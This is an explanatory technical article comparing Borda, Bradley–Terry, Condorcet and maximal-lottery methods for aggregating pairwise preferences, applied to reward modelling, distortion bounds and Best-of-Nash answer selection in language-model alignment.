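The largest error is for A against B, where the model predicts the wrong favourite. It underestimates A's chance against B by 0.185 and overestimates A's chances against C and D by 0.055 and 0.130. These errors sum to zero because the fit only has to match the sum of A's win probabilities. More comparisons wouldn't help, since the win probabilities are already exact and no set of scores can reproduce them.

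### In a round robin, the order is always Borda's

In a round robin, the fitted order always matches the Borda order, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

Suppose the judge compares every pair once, or gives one soft label for each. The condition for the best fit is then

sum over j ≠ i of σ(s_i − s_j) = total wins of i

Now add an imaginary comparison of i with itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2 to the left side, and add 1/2 to the right side to match. The left side becomes a sum over all the candidates, i included:

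F(s_i) = total wins of i + 1/2, where F(x) = sum over all j of σ(x − s_j)

The imaginary comparison makes F the same function for every candidate. Without it, each candidate's sum would leave out its own score, so the sums would differ slightly. F is also strictly increasing, because each of its terms is. So if i has more wins than k, i must have the higher score, and if they have the same number of wins, their scores are equal. Dividing total wins by the number of opponents gives the Borda score, so Bradley–Terry and Borda rank the candidates identically.

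The proof doesn't use the true win probabilities, so it holds even if the judge is inconsistent and the matrix is full of cycles. It also holds if each pair meets m times instead of once, because both sides of each candidate's condition become m times larger. Newman's penalty doesn't change the order either, because it adds the same increasing function of the score to every candidate's condition. Butler and Whelan describe the agreement with the win–loss record as a familiar result.

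In a round robin, then, fitting can change the spacing between candidates' scores but not their order, and the relative spacing may change only slightly. Here B leads A by 0.167 in Borda score and 0.555 in Bradley–Terry score, while C leads D by 0.100 and 0.331, so both gaps grow by a factor of about 3.3. The difference matters more near the ends of the scale. For example, a candidate's Bradley–Terry score grows without limit as its average win probability approaches 1.

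The agreement also means that the main objection to Borda applies to Bradley–Terry. A candidate that beats every rival head-to-head can still fail to rank first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against reward models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

### Uneven comparisons can reverse the order

If some pairs are compared more often than others, each candidate has a different function in place of F, and the proof fails. An example with only A, B and D shows this. As before, A beats both B and D 55% of the time, and B beats D 90% of the time.

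If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, B leads A by 0.36. If the judge has the same preferences but compares A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A leads B by 0.13. The order changes once the judge compares A with B more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

| | True | Fitted, equal comparisons | Fitted, ten times as many of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
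| A against B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| A against D | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| B against D | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The model can't fit all three pairs, so it fits the pair with the most data most closely. With ten times as many comparisons of A and B, its prediction for that pair is nearly right, but its errors for D are larger.

Counting raw wins has the same problem. On the uneven schedule, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B only 49%, because most of B's comparisons are against A, which beats it slightly more than half the time. Calculating each pair's win rate first and then averaging the rates fixes this, giving B 0.675 and A 0.55 however often each pair is compared. Giving every pair equal total weight in the Bradley–Terry fit produces the same order. Both corrections need comparisons of every pair, and a pair with only a few will have a noisy win rate. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* balances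 its data by game instead of by pair, so that a popular game doesn't dominate the ratings.

If the model were true, the schedule would affect only the amount of noise, and every schedule that linked the candidates would lead to the same strengths in the long run. An analyst can check this by refitting the model with different weights. If the order changes by more than noise can explain, one number per candidate doesn't describe the data well.

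Real comparison schedules can be very uneven. Daynauth and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data, where the number of comparisons per model ranged from 954 to 30,416, and the SLAM dataset, where it ranged only from 501 to 529. The rank correlation between Bradley–Terry scores and plain win rates was 0.98 on SLAM and 0.91 on the Arena data. We would expect the lower correlation on the uneven data from the proof, but it doesn't show which of the two Arena rankings is better.

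### When fitting is worth the trouble

Fitting helps most when some pairs are never compared. Suppose the judge compares A with B and B with D equally often, but never A with D. A beats B 55% of the time, and B beats D 90% of the time. Counting puts B first because it wins 67.5% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 55%. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A first. It matches both observed results exactly and multiplies their odds, 11/9 and 9, to predict that A would beat D with odds of 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92.

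If the judge's preferences are consistent, this is an improvement. Counting scored A below B because A's only opponent was strong, while B also played the weaker D. With the missing result filled in, A's average win probability would be 0.733, above B's 0.675. Hamilton and colleagues describe the correction as a count of "effective matches", in which a comparison with a strong opponent counts as less than a full match. Each of A's comparisons with B counts as 0.75 of a match, and 0.55 divided by 0.75 is 0.733.

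In the actual matrix, however, A beats D only 55% of the time. The prediction of 0.92 is badly wrong, and counting gave the correct Borda order after all. The data can't distinguish the two cases because nobody compared A with D. Using the fitted order here means assuming that preferences are consistent, and even twenty comparisons of A and D would be a good test of that assumption.

The assumption is rarely exactly true. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, covering seven games and sports as well as votes on language models. In most of the tests, they estimated ratings from one part of the data and checked whether adding those ratings to a Bradley–Terry model improved its fit to the rest, which they would not do if the model were true. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, although with this much data a test can detect departures too small to matter.

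A model with false assumptions can still be useful, because a more flexible model has more values to estimate. Tang and colleagues also compared systems with one rating per player, such as Elo, against a system with several numbers per player and, on six of the datasets, a table of win rates for each pair. The systems with one rating predicted the next result best on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 players with about 4,600 games each. On the language-model votes, the differences were tiny. When most pairs have played few games against each other, a table of pairwise results is mostly noise, and a rough assumption causes less error.

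These results are about prediction, mostly by Elo and similar systems that update after each game. The evidence on fitting all the results together is more mixed. On the Arena data, Daynauth and colleagues found that a Bradley–Terry fit kept 77% of three-way orderings in which one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo predicted unseen comparisons better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. They attribute the difference to uneven data, which led the Bradley–Terry fit to overestimate models that won most of their comparisons.

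Fitting is therefore most useful when comparisons are sparse and uneven and preferences are roughly consistent, because it can then correct for the strength of the opponents. A complete round robin needs no such correction, so counting wins is enough to get the ranking. The gap between two fitted scores still gives the odds that one item beats the other, and the scores can be put on a familiar scale such as Elo's.

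## What a reward model averages when raters disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from choices made by many people. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. The developer fits one reward model to all the records with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains a policy to write answers with high rewards. The rater's identity is normally not an input to the reward model, so it gives an answer the same score for everyone.

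Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, facts only the rater knew, and mistakes. Training has to combine all these influences into one number per answer.

### The learned order is the Borda order

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores under three assumptions. The first is that the data are unlimited, so the pooled win probabilities are exact. The second is that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. The third is that the reward function can give any answer any score without affecting the others. The proof is the round-robin argument from the previous section.

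In the four-answer example, the reward model therefore scores B above A. If nothing limits how far training can change the policy, the policy ends up writing B every time.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, or give other advice. The utilities below are invented.

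| Students | Share | Reply about the grant | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mean utility | | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If every student picks the reply with the higher utility, the reply that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and its reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant. This raises each higher-income student's utility by 0.05 and lowers each lower-income student's by 0.80, but each preference counts as one vote regardless of its size.

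Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model can get the order of mean utilities wrong even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher mean utility in every pair. In the example with four answers, suppose A is worth 1 to the 55 raters who rank it first and 0 to the other 45, while B, C and D are worth between 0.01 and 0.03 to everyone. The reward model ranks B first, even though A's mean utility is 0.55, B's is about 0.03, and most raters prefer A to B.

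### Percentile ranks instead of utilities

A Borda score averages each rater's percentile rank for an answer:

Borda(i) = average over raters of the share of the pool that the rater places below i

The pool here includes i itself, which counts as half an answer ranked below i. The 55 raters who put A first each give it a percentile of 3.5/4, or 0.875, and the 45 who put it last each give it 0.125. The average, 0.5375, is A's Borda score against this pool.

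Percentiles reduce the weight of extreme preferences. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation above average is 34 percentile points above the middle, but going from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2 points. In the college example, this hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Percentiles also put every rater on the same scale from 0 to 1, whereas averaging utilities requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

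The two averages sometimes rank answers in the same order. The researchers proved that they do, except with some unusual noise distributions, when each answer's utility to a rater is its mean utility plus independent noise from the same distribution for every answer. This assumption reasonably describes careless raters who broadly agree. It doesn't fit the college example, where the students who gain most from the grant reply gain least from the alternative.

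In general, no method can recover the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose the grant reply were worth only 0.25 to lower-income students instead of 1.00. They would still choose it, so the data would be identical, but its mean utility would fall to 0.45, below the other advice's 0.48. A method that always gives the same output for the same data must get the order wrong in one of the two cases. The researchers therefore warn developers not to treat learned rewards as expected utilities.

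### Why a rater might misreport

Raters can sometimes get a result they like better by lying. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda rule picks red even though most of the group put blue first. If two of blue's supporters claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 votes, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

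With only two candidates, raters have no reason to lie. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every deterministic rule under which every candidate can win is open to this kind of manipulation, unless one voter decides everything. Replacing Borda with another such rule wouldn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an open problem for learned voting rules.

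Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive from voting theory and don't test whether raters act on it. One person in a large rating project judges a tiny share of the pairs and so has little influence, but a coordinated group could have more.

### A test on mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. The third model's input didn't indicate which instruction the raters had followed.

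They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe reply and a jailbroken one. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the jailbroken reply higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
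| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distribution, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, in which the model returns a probability distribution over possible scores instead of one score. If some choices favour a kind of reply and others oppose it, the distribution is wide. The low-quantile rule ranks replies by their 0.01 quantile, the score a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. A reply that is very helpful but also harmful ranks low under this rule.

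The improvement came from the cautious rule, since the distribution alone did worse (32.1%) than the standard model (25.1%). In a second version, which used a normal curve for the scores, the cautious rule lowered the figure from 30.5% to 20.3%. The distributions also helped detect the conflict. In the normal-curve version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful data and 77% on the harmless data, but only 53% on the combined data.

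The combined model's 25.1% shows that mixing the instructions matters, but it isn't specific evidence for Borda, because almost any way of averaging the two halves would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. A simulation in the same paper tests the theorem more directly. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, and each was worth its own number up to 0.8. Above that, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and half at zero. Mean utility keeps rising past 0.8, while the Borda score drops from about 0.90 to 0.45. The learned scores followed the Borda score.

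These 2023 results measure how reward models scored prepared replies, not how a chatbot trained on those rewards behaved. Researchers have since studied how much average utility this kind of training can lose and which basic voting principles it can violate.

### Distortion, or how much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

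Their users have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose i over j with probability σ(β × (u(i) − u(j))), where β measures how decisive they are. This noise helps because people report strong preferences more reliably than weak ones. With β = 4.6 in the college example, higher-income students choose the grant reply 44% of the time and lower-income students choose it 98% of the time. It wins 55% of comparisons overall, so the reward model ranks the two replies correctly. Once β exceeds about 10, the other reply wins most comparisons again.

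Some loss remains because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't shift the vote ten times as much. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every win probability is almost exactly one half, so the comparisons can't identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.19, about 2.3 times the others' average of 0.08.

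Gölz and colleagues proved that when each user gives one comparison and there are many candidates, no method can guarantee a distortion below

c = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 4.6, where a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, c is about 2.34. The equilibrium mixture, a lottery over answers explained in the next section, achieves this bound.

| Method | No limit on the policy | Policy must stay close to a reference |
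|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | c | c |
| Reward model | At most c²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

For the reward model, c² is about 5.5 at β = 4.6. The second column matters because developers usually limit how far training can move the policy from the original model. The researchers construct a case in which one popular answer appears in most comparisons, but the original model almost never writes it. The reward model fits the comparisons with that answer well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order. Because of the limit, the policy must choose mainly between those two, and it picks the much worse one. If the selection of one answer for a comparison can depend on the other answer, the reward model's distortion has no upper bound.

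These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested policies on simulated comparisons based on people's ratings of four coffees. A single equilibrium mixture for everyone had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. The paper's method, which can serve different mixtures to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It also guarantees every group in a preset list a distortion that approaches c or better as the data grow.

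A chatbot that uses information about the user can do better than the best single policy. If the college chatbot had access to each student's income group and gave each group its preferred reply, mean utility would be 0.64, compared with 0.60 for always mentioning the grant.

### When answers share features

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward function can score each answer separately. A real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights.

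Ge and colleagues check the reward model against two principles from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers i to j, i gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum of the features can produce, the rewards give the same ranking. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate both. The second failure isn't surprising, because the Borda rule has it too. But Borda satisfies Pareto optimality, so the first failure comes from the shared features.

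In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. The rater values an answer at 0.5 times its first feature plus its second feature. Answer K has features (1, 0), L has (0, 0) and M has (−0.01, 0.01), so the rater ranks them K, M, L. If the fitted reward's weights must have a fixed total size, almost all the weight goes on the first feature, because it separates K from the other two by a wide margin. M then scores about −0.01 and L scores 0, which reverses the rater's preference for M over L. With several raters, the weights stay small without any such limit, because large weights would produce confident predictions about pairs on which the raters disagree.

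More flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto failures can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks with one hidden layer. For weighted sums, they restored Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency could still fail.

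The proofs show that failures can happen but don't establish how often they do. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so Pareto optimality may seldom apply to them. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A violation would then mean giving a higher reward to an answer that is worse on every principle.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both principles in their setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated each principle less often than linear Bradley–Terry training did, on synthetic and real data.

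### How far the Borda theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't actually need every pair to be equally common. Suppose the developer draws both answers independently from the same pool, where answer j has probability q(j). The condition for the best fit becomes

sum over j of q(j) × σ(s_i − s_j) = sum over j of q(j) × p(i,j)

The left side is the same increasing function of s_i for every answer, and the right side is i's Borda score against the pool. The learned order is therefore still a Borda order, but wins against common answers count more. This result applies when both answers are sampled from one model, which is the usual practice.

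The argument fails if the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, for example if a developer always pairs a new model's answer with an old model's. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the theorem to such data. The previous section's example, where comparing A with B ten times as often reversed their order, is one such case.

Another result seems to defend Bradley–Terry training against the majority objection. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the training respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners when a single rater labels each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda theorem. If each pair has only one verdict and the verdicts contain no cycle, the top answer has won every comparison, so Borda and Condorcet agree. But the majority on each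 pair is then just a single rater's verdict. If a different random rater judged each pair in the four-answer example, A would win all three of its comparisons only 17% of the time.

Broad agreement among raters is a better defence, because the Borda order can't contradict a majority when the pooled win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

The assumption that each answer is compared with many others is the hardest to defend. HH-RLHF has only two replies per conversation, so the network must infer how each would compare with other replies from similar cases. Dong and colleagues divide the resulting error into embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match. On three real datasets, more detailed representations reduced embedding loss but increased agreement cost,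 and the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, adding detail to a model can't raise its lowest possible error, because the more detailed model could always copy the simpler one's scores. The paper's example of a three-answer cycle, in which each win has probability 2/3, shows this. If the representation separates all three answers, the best fit gives them equal scores, and all the error is agreement cost. If it merges two of them, the cycle is no longer visible, and the same amount of error becomes embedding loss. When such a cycle comes from raters who are each consistent, adding the rater or group behind each choice to the model's input would remove it.

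## Head-to-head winners, cycles and equilibrium mixtures

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate with probability above one half. In the four-answer example, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of B, C and D 55% of the time. The Borda score and the Bradley–Terry fit both put B first because they add up how often each answer wins. B is the wrong choice if the aim is to find an answer that no rival usually beats, since A usually beats it.

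### Counting the opponents a candidate beats

A candidate's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats more than half the time. A scores 3, B scores 2, C scores 1 and D scores 0. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it beats all n − 1 opponents, while every other candidate loses to it and so scores at most n − 2. In the X, Y, Z cycle, each candidate beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three tie with a score of 1.

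Copeland scores ignore the size of each win, which makes them fragile. If better data lower A's win probability against each opponent from 0.55 to 0.49, A's Copeland score falls from the highest possible to the lowest.

| Answer | Copeland, A at 0.55 | Copeland, A at 0.49 | Borda, A at 0.55 | Borda, A at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.490 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.417 | 0.437 |
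| D | 0 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.337 |

A falls from first to last by Copeland score, although the judge still prefers it almost half the time. It stays second by Borda score.

Sampling noise can have the same effect. If A's true win probabilities are 0.55 and the judge compares each pair 100 times, A wins all three matchups only about 55% of the time. This rises to about 93% with 400 comparisons per pair. B gets the highest Borda score more than 99.9% of the time with only 100 comparisons per pair.

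### A lottery that no candidate beats

When there is no Condorcet winner, every candidate loses to or ties with some other one. A lottery over candidates can still avoid losing. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly pick a candidate, and the player whose candidate the judge prefers wins. If the first player picks candidate i with probability π(i) and the second picks j, the first player wins with probability

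sum over i of π(i) × p(i,j)

where p(j,j) is one half. An equilibrium mixture is a lottery π for which this sum is at least one half for every j. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players have the same options. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each of them therefore has a lottery that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other does.

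Finding the mixture is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

maximise v

subject to: sum over i of π(i) × p(i,j) ≥ v for every j; sum over i of π(i) = 1; every π(i) ≥ 0

At the solution, v is one half. Voting theorists call the result a maximal lottery, and game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium.

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability in the equilibrium mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, an equilibrium that always picks the same candidate exists only when there is a Condorcet winner, and that it is then the only equilibrium. In the four-answer example, the equilibrium therefore picks A every time. If A's win probabilities fall to 0.49, B becomes the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium picks B every time, so it is as sensitive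 to small changes in win probabilities as the Copeland score.

When there is a cycle, the equilibrium mixture doesn't always randomize between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.53, so the mixture always picks the fourth. Cycles affect the choice of winner only when they involve the best candidates.

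### Solving the X, Y, Z cycle

Suppose all three candidates have some chance of selection in the X, Y, Z example. Each must then win exactly half its comparisons with the mixture. None can win more than half, or the mixture wouldn't be an equilibrium, and their average has to be one half because the mixture ties with itself. Two of these conditions are enough to find the probabilities:

1. Z wins 10 points more than half its comparisons with X and 10 points fewer than half with Y. To break even, it must meet X and Y equally often, so X and Y have the same probability.
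2. X wins 40 points more than half its comparisons with Y and 10 points fewer than half with Z. To break even, it must meet Z four times as often as Y.

| Candidate | Borda score | Probability in the equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.65 | 1/6 |
| Y | 0.35 | 1/6 |
| Z | 0.50 | 2/3 |

The Borda rule picks X because X beats Y 90% of the time. In the game, that advantage matters little, because a player who expects to face X will avoid Y. X then mostly meets Z, which beats X 60% of the time.

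In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability in the mixture is proportional to the winning margin in the matchup between the other two. A candidate can therefore lose probability by improving. If X beat Y 99% of the time instead of 90%, X's Borda score would rise from 0.65 to 0.695, but its probability would fall from 0.167 to 0.145, while Z's would rise.

### What the lottery costs someone who wants one answer

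The guarantee applies to the lottery, not to each answer drawn from it. The user gets Z two times in three, and Z loses to Y 60% of the time. The user gets Y one time in six, and Y loses to X 90% of the time. The user may also get different answers when they repeat a question.

Randomising protects against an opponent who knows your strategy. Someone who always picks X, or always picks Z, wins only 40% of the time against such an opponent, while the mixture wins 50%. However, the mixture lowers the answer's average Borda score to 0.50, compared with 0.65 for always picking X. The protection is useful in an actual contest, but a person who just wants a good answer to read has no opponent, so it's hard to see why they should accept the lower score.

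The lottery is easier to defend when the win probabilities are vote shares and a developer has to serve everyone who voted. In an even version of Condorcet's cycle, where three equal groups each have a different favourite, the mixture gives each favourite a one-third chance. Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, since training on a reward model without limits tends to settle on a single answer. However, minorities lose this protection when there is a Condorcet winner. In the four-answer example, the lottery would always choose A, even though 45 raters rank it last.

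### The case from voting theory

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers should train language models towards maximal lotteries instead of the Borda winner, partly because a maximal lottery always respects a majority. In their five-voter colour example, where three people rank blue first, the maximal lottery gives blue all the probability, whereas the Borda rule picks red.

Maximal lotteries also depend less on which other options are available. If green weren't an option, both rules would pick blue by three votes to two. Adding green, which is nobody's first choice, changes the Borda winner to red but leaves the lottery unchanged. Adding a clone, a near-copy that every voter ranks next to the original, doesn't help or hurt the other options. When there is a cycle, though, an added option can still change the result. With only X and Z available, Z gets all the probability, but adding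 Y gives X a one-in-six chance.

The most ambitious argument for maximal lotteries concerns Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can at once respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point to a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt on rules that rank lotteries instead of single options. Under certain conditions, exactly one such rule satisfies versions of Arrow's requirements and treats all voters equally, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. The conditions restrict how each person may compare lotteries, so the result is only as convincing as those restrictions. Comparisons between single answers don't show whether real raters satisfy them.

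The researchers also trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When trained with a reward model, it nearly always said red in the five-voter example, and it settled on one arbitrary colour when the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle. When trained towards the maximal lottery, it said blue in the five-voter example and named each colour about a third of the time in the cycle. This shows that training can produce the predicted behaviour when there are only three possible answers, but open-ended text is much harder.

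When a task is open-ended, no single answer is likely to beat every other text a model could write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. A Smith set always exists, and a maximal lottery picks only from it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries. Picking from the Smith set is reassuring only if the set is small, and in the X, Y, Z example it contains all three candidates, including Y.

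Gölz and colleagues showed that when raters report strong preferences more reliably than weak ones, the equilibrium mixture also achieves the best possible guarantee on average utility.

### What the equilibrium leaves out

As long as A beats every other answer, it gets all the probability in the mixture. The results among B, C and D have no effect, whether B beats C and D 99% of the time or loses to both. Ignoring these results matters most when the win probabilities come from one unsure judge, because the size of B's wins is then good evidence.

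The mixture also doesn't provide the full ranking that a leaderboard needs. Probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 put A first but leave B, C and D tied. Removing the winner and solving again breaks the tie, giving the order A, B, C, D in this example. But in the X, Y, Z example, X and Y have the same probability, although X beats Y 90% of the time.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, observe that several other methods for handling cycles were designed to find a winner and produce a ranking only as an afterthought. Their method scores candidates using a random walk. The walker moves from each candidate to candidates that beat it, and larger defeats make a move more likely. The walker sometimes stays put, more often at candidates with large wins, and occasionally jumps to a random candidate. A candidate's score is the share of time the walker spends there. With 100 votes per pair, this method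 ranks the four answers in the order A, B, C, D and the cycle in the order X, Z, Y. It therefore agrees with Condorcet when there is a clear winner and, in this cycle, with Borda. Because of the random jumps, it could in theory fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, but Todd and Volić found no such case in nearly 2,000 elections and more than 20,000 internet polls.

### Best-of-Nash

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, apply the equilibrium to choosing among a model's answers without any further training. Their method, Best-of-Nash, has four steps:

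1. Draw N answers to the prompt from the language model.
2. Use a preference model to estimate the win probability for every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons when N is 64.
3. Solve the linear program for the equilibrium mixture.
4. Draw one answer from the mixture.

The preference model makes mistakes, so the mixture may not be an equilibrium under the true win probabilities. To measure how far off it is, let w be the highest true win probability that any answer has against the mixture. The researchers use the duality gap, 2w − 1, which is 0 for a true equilibrium and 1 if some answer always beats the mixture. They proved that

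duality gap ≤ 3 × ε × C, provided that N ≥ 4 × ln(2/ε) × C

Here ε is the preference model's typical (root-mean-square) error on pairs of answers drawn from the language model. C measures how well the language model's samples cover the possible answers, and equals one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. With ten equally likely answers and an error of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.30, so no answer beats the mixture more than 65% of the time. This guarantee requires 212 samples.

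The two factors multiply because ε is the preference model's average error over the answers the model usually writes, and the mixture might concentrate on rare answers, where the error can be much larger. A smaller part of the bound allows for the chance that the strongest rival never appears in the sample.

The bound is too weak to be useful for ordinary text. Even with an error of 0.01, it falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only if every possible answer has a probability above 3%. Most replies a language model could write are far less likely than that.

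No other method can do much better by this measure. To prove this, Hosseini and colleagues consider K equally likely answers. The preference model predicts that the first answer beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is small, and that the others all tie. Its predictions are right except for the first answer against the second. In one case, the first answer beats the second with probability 1/2 + 3δ. In the other, the second beats the first with probability 1/2 + δ.

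The preference model's predictions are the same in both worlds, so any method must choose the same mixture in both. Always picking the first answer leaves a gap of at least 2δ in the second world, and never picking it leaves a gap of at least 2δ in the first. The best compromise is to pick the first answer half the time, which leaves a gap of at least δ in one of the worlds. In terms of error and coverage, δ is ε × C/(2√2). The upper and lower bounds are therefore both proportional to ε × C, although the upper bound is about 8.5 times larger.

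This proof formally confirms the complaint about small margins. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, if the preference model is off by 0.10 on a single pair, a different answer becomes the only unbeaten one, so the equilibrium is impossible to identify. The error doesn't change the Borda winner, which is the first answer in both worlds, with a score of about 0.54 even in the world where it loses to the second.

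A faster method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small corrections. It starts with equal weights and scores each answer by its average win probability against the current mixture. It then increases the weights of high-scoring answers, repeats the process, and averages the mixtures from all the rounds. The first round's scores are Borda scores, so X gains weight at first in the X, Y, Z example. As Y becomes rarer and X more common, Z starts to score better.

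### Does the equilibrium choose better answers?

Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summarization), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 64 answers per prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each selected answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged each pair in both orders, and the comparison counted as a draw if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of draws.

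| Dataset | No selection | Borda | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

Selecting from 64 answers improved the win rate by about 10 to 25 points, but the choice of selection rule made little difference. Best-of-Nash beat Borda by 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 points, which is within sampling error for 100 prompts. The standard error of a single win rate can be as high as 5 points. The standard error of the gap is probably nearer 3, because the two rules often choose the same answer. Confirming a one-point advantage would take roughly 3,000 prompts.

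The researchers explain the similar results by checking how often the methods had to pick the same answer. In 73.8% of the 64-answer samples, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so every method in the table would return it. They argue that this reflects the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, since Borda has no guarantee in the remaining samples. Borda does lack the equilibrium's guarantee, which concerns performance against the strongest rival in the sample, but the experiment didn't test that guarantee because it measured wins against a reference answer.

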